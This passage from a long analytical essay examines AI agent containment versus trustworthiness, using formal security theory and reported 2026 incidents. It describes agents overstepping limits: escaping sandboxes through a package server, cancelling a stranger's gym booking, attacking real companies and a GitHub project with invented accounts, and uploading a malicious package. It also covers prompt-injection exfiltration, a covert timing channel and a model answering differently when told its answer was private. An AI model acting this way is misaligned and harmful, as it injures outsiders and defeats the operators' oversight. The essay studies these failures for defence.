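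Much of the evidence from OpenAI fits this reading too. The shared login violated the 1975 principle of least privilege. In a separate episode on 19 July, agents took control of a machine at OpenAI through a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. OpenAI's repairs were also conventional. It moved the research containers into microVMs, at first blocked all their outbound access, and removed Artifactory from that environment.

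The other reading is that every flaw and every permitted service becomes a greater risk as agents become more capable. Suppose a boundary has k weak points, counting both unknown flaws and permitted services that give more access than the operator realises, and an agent has a probability q of finding and exploiting each one, independently of the others. The boundary then holds with probability (1 − q)^k. With 20 weak points and q at 0.1%, it holds 98% of the time. If a more capable model raises q to 5%, the same configuration holds only 36% of the time.

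The independence assumption understates the defender's risk. OpenAI's agents shared credentials and techniques on their message board, so a discovery in one run made the next run easier. The model behind most of the attack had also trained during the weeks when Artifactory was leaking, and OpenAI found that it probed off-limits infrastructure more as one of the training runs progressed. A model trained in a sandbox with a hole can therefore learn to look for holes in later ones. AISI has built a benchmark that measures how well models break out of containers, so developers can track at least part of this trend before an accident happens.

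Each reading serves someone's interests. If configuration is to blame, the models are sound and developers can keep building them while engineers correct the settings. Anthropic calls its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Irregular, which tests models, raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million. It can recover more easily from a wrong setting than from a finding that nobody can contain the models it tests.

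Blaming a sandbox failure on the model's capability makes the developer's product look impressive. Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI's report recommends that organisations adopt more AI for defence, which OpenAI sells. Irregular also benefits from the focus on capability, since it warns that existing safeguards may not be enough for stronger models and calls for more research on evaluation security.

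These interests are a reason to examine each case separately. Misconfiguration almost completely explains the escapes in the Irregular tests. The models got out through an open connection, and Anthropic says that Claude then used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Some capability was still necessary, because the same fault would have been harmless, and probably undiscovered, with a model that couldn't exploit a weak password.

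It explains less of what happened at OpenAI. Stopping the evaluations in May or June would have prevented the attack, and not doing so was a failure of management. But by 7 July, OpenAI had rebuilt the server, blocked the known routes and reported the vulnerability to the manufacturer, as a competent operator usually does after a break-in. This would often be enough against an attacker who needs weeks to find the next flaw. A well-configured sandbox would have held only if "well-configured" means that the package server has no undiscovered flaws, and no administrator can check for that.

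An operator can still plan for undiscovered flaws by assuming that a capable agent may take control of any service it can reach. For the accounts agent, the operator would consider what harm the mail server and the payment system could do under the agent's control, as well as what they do when they work properly. An agent that processes invoices with its normal safeguards on is much less likely to look for such flaws than one told to hack, though tests of hacking agents can't measure how much less. The mistake at Irregular could happen in any office, but it is easy to catch. Before the agent handles its first invoice, and after every change to the network, an administrator can run a script in the container that tries to reach an outside address, and confirm that the attempt fails.

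## Harm done with permitted actions

An agent can do harm using only actions that its sandbox allows. Such harm within permissions requires neither a kernel flaw nor a connection left open by mistake. Every effect stays inside the policy (E(p) ⊆ P), but someone can still lose files, money or a place in a queue.

### Three cases

Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, and a proxy checks outgoing traffic against an allowlist. The product needs Anthropic's own servers to work, so their address, api.anthropic.com, is on the list. An outside report described how an attacker could exploit that entry. The attacker gets a file with hidden instructions into a folder that the user has shared with the agent. The file also contains the attacker's API key, a password that identifies the customer making a request. Claude follows the instructions, reads the other files in the folder and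 uploads them to Anthropic's file storage with the attacker's key. The proxy allows the upload because the destination is on its list, so the files reach the attacker's account even though, in Anthropic's words, the sandbox "worked perfectly".

Removing the address from the allowlist would have disabled the product, so Anthropic blocked the upload by adding a check on whose key the request carries. A second proxy, inside the virtual machine, now passes only requests that carry that machine's own session token. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because, on Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks like a request from any other customer.

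In the Australian gym case, the agent had no boundary to break. NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* retells an ABC News report about a man named Andrew who was trying an agent program called OpenClaw, with Claude as its model. He asked it to book a popular morning class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and reserved a class months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew also asked whether it could move him from fourth to first on the waiting list for a class later that week. It replied that it had removed another customer from the list while testing what it could do. He told it to undo this, but it couldn't.

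According to the agent's log, quoted by CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition for AI security, the booking system had no checks on cancelling other people's reservations, and the agent had tried cancelling the reservation of the person in first place. One removal would have moved Andrew only from fourth to third, which wasn't what he had asked about. ASD (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate, nevertheless describes the removal as achieving the task in an unintended way and treats it as specification gaming. A simpler reading is that Andrew asked whether something was possible and the agent found out by doing it. The evidence is largely his account and the log, since the company behind the software told ABC that it didn't discuss specific security matters.

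Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) groups the gym case with the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, because in both cases people set the goal and agents improvised the means. The remedies differ because OpenAI's agents had to get past a boundary, while Andrew's agent used a function that the booking system offered it. CoSAI classes the gym case as a failure of authorisation rather than containment, because the system limited which functions the agent could call but not whose reservation it could cancel. The gym's software would have prevented the harm if it had checked that the person cancelling a place was the one who held it. Requiring Andrew's approval before any action that affects someone else, as ASD recommends, would also have helped. ASD's advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks would probably not have stopped him from using the agent, because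 booking a gym class looks low-risk.

In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt with a friendly request to run it, and the employee launched Claude Code with it. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt included instructions to read the file that held the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude followed these instructions in 24 of 25 runs. This figure measures how reliably Claude follows this one prompt, not how many employees would paste it in.

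Anthropic explains that the model's defences failed because they are built around what the user intends, and here the user had supplied the request. Tighter containment would have stopped the theft. An egress rule would have blocked the upload whatever the reason for it, and a filesystem boundary would have kept the credentials file out of reach. Neither would hinder the employee much, because no ordinary coding task involves posting cloud passwords to an unknown server. The set of permitted actions, P, was larger than the work required, so least privilege would have been a complete remedy.

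Least privilege is not enough to prevent the harm in the Cowork and gym cases if the only choice is to grant or withhold access to a whole service. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, and an agent that manages bookings has to be able to cancel one. Withdrawing either permission would prevent the harm, but it would also block the legitimate work that needs it.

### The indistinguishability argument

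The Cowork and gym cases are examples of a general problem. A sandbox allows or blocks actions based on the events it detects, and a harmful action may produce the same events as a needed one. Containment therefore can't guarantee trustworthy conduct, meaning, roughly, that the agent uses its access as the people it works for would want.

A run is a complete sequence of actions that an agent could take, together with the circumstances in which it takes them, such as who really owns a bank account. The sandbox registers only part of a run, for instance the files opened and the addresses contacted. Let obs(s) be what it registers of run s. A policy is a rule D that assigns "permit" or "block" to each possible observation. Suppose that the company needs run g, that run h is harmful, and that obs(g) = obs(h).

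1. The sandbox's decision on any run s is D(obs(s)), because D has no other input.
2. Since obs(g) = obs(h), D(obs(g)) = D(obs(h)), so the policy permits both runs or blocks both.

In the accounts department, the agent's scripts run in a container, a proxy permits four destinations, and payments have a ceiling of €5,000. In one run, the agent reads the packaging supplier's invoice and proposes a payment of €4,180 to the supplier's account. In another, hidden white text in the PDF misleads the model, and the agent proposes paying the same amount to a thief's account. In both runs, the script opens one file, makes no connection and prints a total. The proxy registers the same calls to the same services, and the amount is under the ceiling. If the allowlist includes the payment system, the fraudulent proposal reaches the queue. Removing the payment system from the allowlist would block that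 proposal, but it would also prevent all supplier payments.

A cleverer rule of the same kind doesn't help. The argument already covers rules that use the agent's whole history, because obs(s) may include everything the sandbox has registered since the run began. A rule that decides at random blocks both runs equally often, so a company that uses one to stop 90% of such thefts also stops 90% of the matching correct payments.

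The proof's practical importance depends on whether such pairs exist outside an example, and they seem to be common. Raftari notes that a system for testing hacking agents must distinguish an authorised attack on a simulated target from the same attack on a real service, and that the ability to reach an address doesn't establish which it is. Authorisation can also lapse while an action waits. In the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe a queued message that becomes invalid when the contact changes or approval is withdrawn, even though its text stays the same.

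None of this implies that the agent will produce h. An agent that ignores white text proposes the correct payment every time in the same sandbox. Whether the company loses €4,180 therefore depends on the model, the clerk and what suppliers send, not on the boundary.

### What a monitor can enforce

The limit described so far comes from missing information. Separate research examines what a monitor can enforce when it registers every step a program takes. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) answers this for mechanisms that follow a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to violate a policy. This class includes reference monitors, firewalls and most of the mechanisms that enclose the accounts agent.

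Such a mechanism handles one run at a time, has no information about the future, and has to act at some definite step. A policy that it can enforce must therefore meet three conditions:

1. It judges each run alone, without comparing it to other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right. The program might stop before the later step arrives.
3. Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

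Computer scientists call a policy of this form a safety property, and paraphrase it as "nothing bad ever happens". The term is narrower than "safety" in "AI safety", and a rule such as "no proposal above €5,000" is a safety property even if it makes no one safer.

One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states and starts in "nothing read", where the program may do anything. The first file read moves it to "file read", and if the program then tries to send, the monitor terminates it. A similar rule about the supplier database would be far too strict for the accounts agent, which looks up contract prices to write to suppliers about mismatches. Schneider also warns that the rule depends on the definition of "send", since a system may contain many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden. The Cowork upload used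 one of these hidden ways. An engineer who thought of api.anthropic.com as the address of the model might not have counted a request to it as sending files.

Some reasonable demands are not safety properties. "Every valid invoice eventually gets paid" fails the third condition, because at any moment the agent might still pay. Adding a deadline such as "within 30 days" fixes this, because an unpaid invoice then violates the rule on a definite date. But the monitor still can't enforce the deadline, because halting the agent doesn't stop time from passing. Schneider makes this point about a limit on the number of seconds a user may wait for a resource. A mechanism that can only halt the agent therefore can't protect against harm by omission, such as late fees or a supplier who stops delivering.

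Monitors that can do more than halt a program can enforce more policies. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) models such monitors as edit automata, which can suppress an action that the program attempts or insert one on its behalf. An edit automaton can therefore treat a series of actions much like a database transaction, holding them back while the program carries on as if they had gone through, and releasing them once the series turns out to be valid.

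Ligatti and colleagues set two requirements for these monitors, soundness and transparency. A monitor is sound if everything it lets out obeys the policy, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of every run that already obeys the policy. They proved that edit automata can meet both requirements for every computable safety property that permits a program to do nothing, and for some policies that aren't safety properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit". The monitor enforces this policy by releasing nothing until the program requests the audit. The indistinguishability argument implies that a monitor can't be both sound and transparent about fraud if it can't distinguish a fraudulent run from a correct one.

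The accounts department's payment queue works something like an edit automaton. Proposals wait there until the clerk reviews them in the afternoon, and the company can discard a day's proposals without any money moving. An email can't be held this way if the agent needs the reply to continue. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the answer, examine what the program does with it, and then take the email back. The gym cancellation had the same problem. The agent was testing whether the booking system would accept the request, and it could learn this only from the system itself. By the time the system answered, it had removed the other customer from the list.

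Even where a monitor can hold actions back, it gains time and not judgement. Somebody still has to establish whether the €4,180 is owed.

### Leaks

Leaks are hard to prevent through containment, even though containment seems best suited to that task because a leak depends on where data goes. Lampson (1973) described the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, where a customer gives private data to a program somebody else wrote and wants to keep it from passing the data to the program's owner. The company is in a similar position when it opens its supplier records to an agent that may follow a stranger's instructions.

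Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are files or memory that the program writes and someone else reads later. OpenAI's agents used the package server this way, as a message board. Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. In his example, the amount on the bill for the service can encode a message. Covert channels are not meant to carry information. For instance, a program can vary how much it computes and how much it uses the disk, and another program on the same machine can read the message from changes in the machine's speed.

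The accounts agent could use the timing of its emails as a covert channel. Suppose it sends a reply on an even minute for a 0 and on an odd minute for a 1. An eighteen-digit account number is about 60 bits, so 60 emails would carry it to a supplier who knows the code, even if each email were polite, accurate and correctly addressed.

A program that never calls any other program can't leak in these ways, but Lampson dismisses total isolation as impractical. He proposes masking, in which the customer determines what the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The customer would work out the bill in advance, for example, which Lampson compares to companies' purchase orders. The accounts department does the same when it checks an invoice against an order. It could also mask the agent's emails by sending every supplier a fixed template at five o'clock, but the agent could then no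 longer explain an unusual discrepancy. A less demanding option is to tolerate some leakage and limit how much a channel can carry.

Lampson set aside another danger, that the program "may not perform as advertised". He saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program, but he took some comfort in the fact that wrong outputs leave the customer with evidence. That evidence is more useful when an invoice has been paid twice than when a wrong payment looks right in the records.

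Even a complete record of one run may not reveal a leak. Suppose an agent promises a supplier a reply on either Tuesday or Wednesday, and a competitor's price is either low or high. If the agent chooses the day without regard to the price, all four combinations can occur, and the supplier learns nothing about the price from the day. Now suppose a second agent says Tuesday only when the price is low and Wednesday only when it is high. The supplier can then tell the price from the day. But the first agent could also have produced either of these runs, so any test that examines runs one at a time and passes the first agent must also pass the second.

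Schneider uses similar reasoning to show that a policy forbidding information flow fails his first condition, so no monitor in his class can enforce exactly that policy. Monitors that prevent leaks enforce a stricter policy, such as the ban on sending after reading.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general theory of policies about sets of runs. Let R be the set of all runs that an agent can produce. An ordinary property is a set T of acceptable runs, and the agent satisfies it if R ⊆ T. A hyperproperty is a set H of acceptable sets of runs, and the agent satisfies it if R ∈ H. Secure information flow must be stated as a hyperproperty because it depends on which runs occur together in R.

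Preventing leaks is one of several requirements that nobody can judge from individual runs. Finkbeiner's overview, *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025), also includes knowledge and robustness. Consistency, one of the qualities that behavioural assurance looks for, appears to be another. To check whether the agent is as strict with large suppliers as with small ones, somebody has to compare logs of invoices from both.

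### What undecidability proves

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) uses the theory of computation to make a more sweeping claim, that no program can determine in advance, for any program and input, whether running that program will harm people. Suppose such a program exists, and call it Harm. Given an arbitrary program T and its input, we can build a new program that first runs T on that input and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when T finishes, so Harm would solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve that problem, so Harm can't exist.

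The proof is sound, and it shows that no algorithm gives a correct answer about harm for every possible program. A cautious sandbox doesn't need that answer, nor does it need to predict whether T will finish. The constructed program can run in a container with no network access and a time limit of 60 seconds. If T is still running after 60 seconds, the container shuts it down. If T finishes sooner, the program attempts its harmful step, which fails as long as the policy doesn't permit it.

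Analysis before a run can also be cautious, accepting only programs it can prove safe. It will then reject some harmless programs, but Schneider points out that excluding additional runs never violates a policy that a monitor can enforce. Ligatti and colleagues cite a result by Hamlen, Schneider and Morrisett that monitors with access to a program's text can enforce strictly more policies than analysis before the run can.

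The sandbox worked in the example because the policy forbids the harmful step. If the harmful step is permitted, such as a payment proposal, the container does not help. This has nothing to do with undecidability, since the correct payment and the fraudulent one are both certain to finish within a few seconds. For an office that wants to know whether its agent might pay a thief, the two-line argument about identical observations is therefore more relevant than the undecidability argument.

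### Observing more

One reply to the indistinguishability argument is to give the monitor better information, which often works. Anthropic fixed Cowork by having the monitor check a request's token as well as its destination. The company paying the supplier could similarly have the gateway compare the account number in each proposed payment with the one on file. The white text would then achieve nothing, because the thief's account number would not match the supplier's.

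After each improvement, the argument still applies to the remaining pairs. Suppose the packaging supplier delivers 400 units and invoices 440. The supplier, account, amount and order match, so the company pays €380 for the 40 units that never arrived. A link to the warehouse's count would reveal the shortfall, unless somebody there signed for 440 units without counting them. Every new source of information has to be correct, so the warehouse's records and the people who keep them become part of the trusted computing base.

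The argument applies only when a harmful run looks like a needed one, and with enough information none would. In practice, some of the facts don't exist yet when the monitor has to decide. If a supplier asks for payment in advance, no record can show whether it will deliver. Other facts depend on what a text means. An email confirming a debt may also give up the company's right to complain about damaged goods, and a rule about recipients and attachments can't express the difference between that email and a harmless confirmation. Zhou and Zhang note that the available observations determine which requirements a rule-based check can express.

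The aftermath of the phishing exercise shows how much a text's effect can depend on its reader. Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in the company's internal chat to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some internal agents read the chat, so the prompt could act as an attack on them. Anthropic added a marker string to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

More detailed rules on actions and data can catch much of this harm, but a check that has to judge meaning needs a person or another model, and both sometimes make mistakes. Such checks may still be very useful, but they don't provide a guarantee that holds for every program.

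### Permitting almost nothing

Under the proof, the company can still block both runs. If P is empty, the agent does no harm and no work, and Schneider mentions this extreme case as a warning about strict policies. Less drastic restrictions are more useful. If the company lowers the ceiling on a proposal to €500, the most it can lose to bad proposals falls from €100,000 a day to €10,000, and the packaging invoice goes to a person. The same problem remains for invoices under €500, but less money is at stake, and many companies would reasonably accept that.

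*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines an "oracle", a hypothetical AI much more intelligent than people that acts on the world only by answering questions. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an AI with freedom to act but would remain potentially dangerous. Its answers still influence whoever reads them. In Lampson's terms, the answers are a legitimate channel, and closing that channel would make the oracle useless.

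An AI agent in an office might have no email, payment tool or database access, and only display "pay" or "don't pay" when a clerk gives it an invoice. Even if the containment were flawless, a clerk who followed a wrong "pay" would still send €4,180 to the wrong place. No filter on the output could prevent this, because a wrong "pay" is identical to a correct one.

Restricting the oracle to one-word answers reduces what an attacker can achieve. Such an answer can't supply a new account number or persuade the clerk to skip a check. It can only determine which of two actions the clerk takes, and the clerk was already prepared to take either. An oracle that writes a paragraph could explain that the supplier has changed banks, give the new account number, and add that a colleague has already confirmed it. A clerk who phones the supplier about every change of account would still lose little to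 a bad oracle, but may well have stopped phoning after 300 correct answers.

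## A contained agent and a trustworthy agent

Containment is a relation between an agent and its surroundings. An agent is contained to a policy P if P permits everything the agent can read, change or send from where it runs. If an engineer copied the accounts agent onto a laptop that holds an administrator's password, the agent would no longer be contained, even though it had not changed.

Trustworthiness is an agent's disposition to act acceptably with the authority it has been given, even where nothing would prevent or detect misuse. Let G be the authority granted, such as read access to the supplier database and the right to propose payments, and let C(G) be the situations that could arise under it. An agent is trustworthy with G if it acts acceptably in nearly every situation in C(G), giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would do more harm.

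The definition includes the grant because trustworthiness depends on the authority in question. A bookkeeper may deserve a company's trust with the petty cash but be incompetent with its investments. "Acceptably" covers outsiders as well as the people who gave the authority, so the gym agent that took a stranger off the waiting list would fail even if its user had been pleased. A disposition concerns what something would do. Just as a glass is fragile even while it sits in a cupboard, an agent can be untrustworthy for years without doing any harm.

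### Reliable, robust, aligned, obedient

People often use these four words as if they meant trustworthy.

A reliable agent does its job the same way every time. Suppose the accounts agent proposes payment of every invoice under €500 without reading it. The clerk can predict its output, but anyone who knows the rule could submit a false invoice for €499 and the agent would propose paying it. An agent that times out on a third of the invoices and leaves them for the clerk is unreliable, but it doesn't misuse anything.

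A robust agent resists manipulation. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security-testing company Gray Swan, prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5% to 6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. In one of the Irregular tests, the same model broke into a real company's web application, downloaded its users' email addresses and deleted an account, even though no attacker had planted an instruction.

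An aligned agent has the same aims as the people it works for, but it can still make mistakes that harm them. For example, it might misread a warranty clause as a right to a refund and withhold €600 from the company's packaging supplier, which then stops delivering.

An obedient agent does what its user tells it to do. If the clerk asks it to split a €9,000 invoice to get round the limit, it complies, whereas a trustworthy agent would refuse or refer the matter to someone who can approve the full sum. Claude obeyed in the phishing exercise and sent off an employee's cloud credentials. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. That may be true, but a company would be unlikely to give its passwords to a contractor it knew would do this.

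### The four combinations

For the accounts agent, the combinations look like this:

| | Trustworthy with payment proposals | Not trustworthy with them |
|---|---|---|
| **Contained** | Proposes what the company owes. If a forged invoice deceives it, the ceiling limits the loss. | Can make bad proposals every day, up to the ceiling. |
| **Not contained** | Proposes what the company owes, but one deception or faulty script could reach the payroll. | Nothing limits how often it does harm or how much. |

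The company can check whether an agent is contained, but it can only estimate whether the agent is trustworthy. An agent can also escape containment without any change in its trustworthiness. OpenAI's agents, for example, were contained, at least on paper, until they found a way through the package server.

### Two agents with one record, and a ring

Two hypothetical agents, A and B, spend a year in a company's accounts department without access to the payment system. They read invoices, add up the lines and report mismatches, and their logs are identical. Then the company connects both to the payment system. A proposes payments that the company owes. B does the same until the system rejects a proposal that lacks an order number. B then copies a number from an old order to get the proposal through.

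B need not have hidden anything. It had a bad habit that didn't show for a year because it had no payment tool. If we treat an agent as a function from situations to actions, A and B agree on every situation without a payment tool and differ on some that include one. The logs cover only situations without one, so a longer log of the same kind wouldn't tell them apart. The two agents look alike to anyone who reads their records, just as the two runs in the indistinguishability argument look alike to the sandbox.

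The record still has some value, since an agent that was careless with totals would probably be careless with payments. But the record is clean partly because a strict sandbox removes chances to do something wrong, so it is weakest as evidence when the company wants to widen the agent's access.

The other thought experiment, which is much older, comes from Plato's *Republic*. Glaucon tells of a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges of Lydia, who finds a ring that makes him invisible. He seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon claims that anyone with such a ring would do the same, and that people act justly only because they fear the consequences of injustice. Socrates spends much of the rest of the book arguing that justice is worth having for its own sake.

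Connecting the payment system changes what an agent can do, whereas the ring changes only whether anyone would find out. A trustworthy agent would act equally well with or without the ring. Anthropic ran a small test similar to this on Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most serious of its incidents in the Irregular tests. Researchers paused the model's run at many points and asked whether its actions might be causing real harm. Its answers depended on who would see them. It acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic doesn't consider the effect large, and the test measured only what the model said.

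The ring can't expose every untrustworthy agent. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal evidence in these incidents. A log recorded their harmful actions, but nobody was reading it.

### What models did when the target was real

In the 2026 security tests, several models ran without their usual safeguards and had a chance to harm strangers. At Irregular, they could do so through a connection nobody knew was open. The models' behaviour varied considerably.

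AISI's tests offer the most direct comparison, because the models were deliberately given internet access under the same programme. According to UK AISI, 43 of the 122 runs used Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one (3%). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the Mythos 5 count. A difference in containment could not explain the gap, but an uneven split of the two challenges between the models could explain part of it, and the numbers are small.

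Most of the trouble came from one sustained effort. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes how Mythos 5, after failing to solve the exercise as intended, noticed that a simulated machine contacted the code-hosting site GitHub and wrongly assumed that a stranger's project there belonged to its target. It submitted malicious code to the project. When the maintainer rejected it, the model created accounts under invented names to vouch for it. The maintainer refused again, and the model ran out of time.

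The Irregular tests also involved other Claude models, and in July Anthropic gave a fairly encouraging account of three of them. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, realised that it had broken into a real company and stopped. Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better.

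By September, Anthropic had run replays, in which researchers return a model to a saved point in the run, sometimes edit the text in front of it, and let it continue. The internal model stopped again in only 5.5% of replays of up to ten actions. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would have needed about 120 more actions to reach a 50% chance of stopping. If the decisions were strongly linked, as Anthropic thinks possible, it might have gone on indefinitely.

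The model answered no in 225 of 300 responses when asked whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that the target was real. In 210 of those 225, it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. A rule to stop when the target is real gives little protection if the agent has a task to finish and also decides whether the target is real.

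Mythos 5 had the same weakness in a worse form. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly done so for only about 1%.

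In replays from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to this plan, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of outputs acknowledging that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but hardly changed the share that went ahead. Only a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from using the original route, and even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. Anthropic now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said about them.

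Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of replays, and proof that the business was real made no difference. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining cases involved reading rather than altering anything. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. The model respected explicit prohibitions but almost never checked whether it had permission.

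Timing also affected whether Mythos 5 stopped. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped it in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in 40% when it came three turns earlier. The model was also harder to stop once it had begun the GitHub attack. According to Infobae, an explicit warning about harm to real people before the attack lowered the model's chance of starting it from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped of its own accord in 2% of replays, or 5% with clear evidence that the developers were real. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that three other models started the attack in 0% to 13% of replays from the same point.

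Google's Gemini is the hardest case to judge. It guessed a password at one real company and used exposed credentials at two others. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, as saying, "In all three of these instances, the model stopped." Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google told reporters it didn't regard the behaviour as misalignment. But three stops out of three is weak evidence that Gemini reliably stops, since a model that stops half the time would stop in all three cases one time in eight. Nobody has published replays, and Anthropic's internal model also looked good before its replays. Raftari adds that Gemini stopped only after it had got in. Stopping then was better than continuing, but it should have checked that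 it had the right target before entering.

An agent's trustworthiness depends on its instructions and harness as well as its model, so an operator can sometimes improve it without retraining anything. When Anthropic's researchers gave the internal model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it used the command in every replay, within four turns of losing its original target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had such a command, but it didn't work. The model tried it eight times in all, and went on to break into a stranger's machine.

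Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything. An office agent still gets impossible tasks, such as processing an invoice with no matching order. The company using it could give it an easy way to report that it is stuck.

### Trusting and relying

Some philosophers would object to calling any of these systems trustworthy. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trust from reliance. To trust someone is to depend on their good will, which leaves the truster open to betrayal. Kant's neighbours could rely on his regular habits to tell the time, but if he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them, not betrayed them.

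Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) applies this distinction to AI. Ryan argues that AI has no emotions and can't bear responsibility for what it does, so people can rely on it but can't trust it. He also worries that calling a machine trustworthy diverts responsibility from those who develop and use it. If the accounts agent pays a thief, the supplier can't usefully blame the agent.

C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) describes trust as an attitude of the person who trusts. To trust something, on his account, is to stop questioning whether it will do its part. A climber can trust her rope in this sense even though it has no good will. People can also feel betrayed when such things fail them.

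The dispute is about whether trust requires a certain motive in the trusted party or only a certain attitude in the person who trusts it. To trust an agent in Baier's sense, somebody would have to establish whether it has good will, and present methods are nowhere near able to do that. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The definition of trustworthiness used here covers only conduct, so Ryan could accept it under another name, perhaps "reliability with authority". He would be right to insist that the company and its vendor remain answerable for the payments.

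An agent's motives still matter for predicting its behaviour, because an agent that behaves well only under observation will behave differently when it is unobserved. On Nguyen's account of trust, a clerk who has stopped checking the agent trusts it, whether or not it deserves that trust.

### Doing without one of the two

For some jobs, good design can make a system safe even if the agent inside it is untrustworthy. For example, a malicious script can safely add up invoice lines if it runs in a sealed container and something else checks the total.

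The argument weakens once the agent's permissions include something worth misusing. Even with the ceiling lowered to €500, 20 bad proposals a day could add up to €2.5 million over 250 working days. Few companies of two hundred people could accept that loss. They would accept the ceiling because they expect the actual losses to be far smaller, which is an expectation about how the agent will behave.

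The engineer can rely on the clerk to catch bad proposals, but then the system depends on a trustworthy clerk, who has to establish what the company owes on each invoice. That is a reasonable choice, although the clerk ends up doing much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

An untrustworthy agent is also more likely to probe its sandbox or try to escape. Anthropic gave its models simulated coding and data tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic warns that the exact ranking depends on how the test was built. Still, an undiscovered flaw in a sandbox is much less dangerous if the agent never looks for flaws.

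An agent that seems trustworthy still needs a sandbox, because the company doesn't know whether it is trustworthy. The July account of the internal research model shows how easily a good impression can mislead. If the company knew that its agent was trustworthy, it could reasonably loosen some limits.

Even certainty that an agent is trustworthy wouldn't be enough, because the agent may run code that isn't. Anthropic believes that the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package all belonged to security vendors who examine new packages in sandboxes. If the accounts agent had needed a tool for reading spreadsheets that day and had installed such a package in good faith, its honesty would not have protected the payroll.

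Companies limit even honest employees' access. CoSAI recommends treating an agent as a possible insider threat, where "insider" refers to its capability and access, not its intent. A bookkeeper with a spending limit has no reason to feel accused. A trustworthy agent would also lose little from such a limit, since someone with the authority can approve an invoice that exceeds it.

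## Rules on actions and on the flow of data

A spending limit applies to a payment whatever the agent's reasons for proposing it, and many other rules can work the same way. An action policy is a machine-enforced rule on which tool calls an agent may make, with which arguments and in what circumstances. Information-flow control tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go. Both add a layer of control between the sandbox, which detects little more than files and network addresses, and the model's judgement, which nobody can verify.

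### Permission for each action

Most credentials give access to a whole service, whereas per-action authorisation checks each call for who is acting, on what, and up to which limit. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) proposes a specification for this, the Open Agent Passport. A passport is a signed record that ties an agent to a list of capabilities, such as charging a card, and to limits, such as $5,000 per transaction. Before each tool call, the harness pauses while a small program checks that the passport is active, that it lists the capability, that a policy for that capability exists, and that no rule in the policy forbids the call's arguments. The program denies the call at the first failed check, and the harness denies it if the program is unavailable. No language model takes part in the decision, so if a persuasive email leads the agent to request a forbidden call, the program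 still denies it.

In Uchibeke's example, an agent with a $100 limit tries to charge $500. A sandbox allows the call because the payment service is a permitted destination, but the passport check blocks it.

The agent that took a stranger off a gym's waiting list had a capability that its user might well need, which was cancelling a reservation. A passport that merely listed this capability would not have helped, even with a limit of one cancellation a day. The rule also has to cover the resource. Let u be the principal, the person for whom the agent acts, and let r be a reservation:

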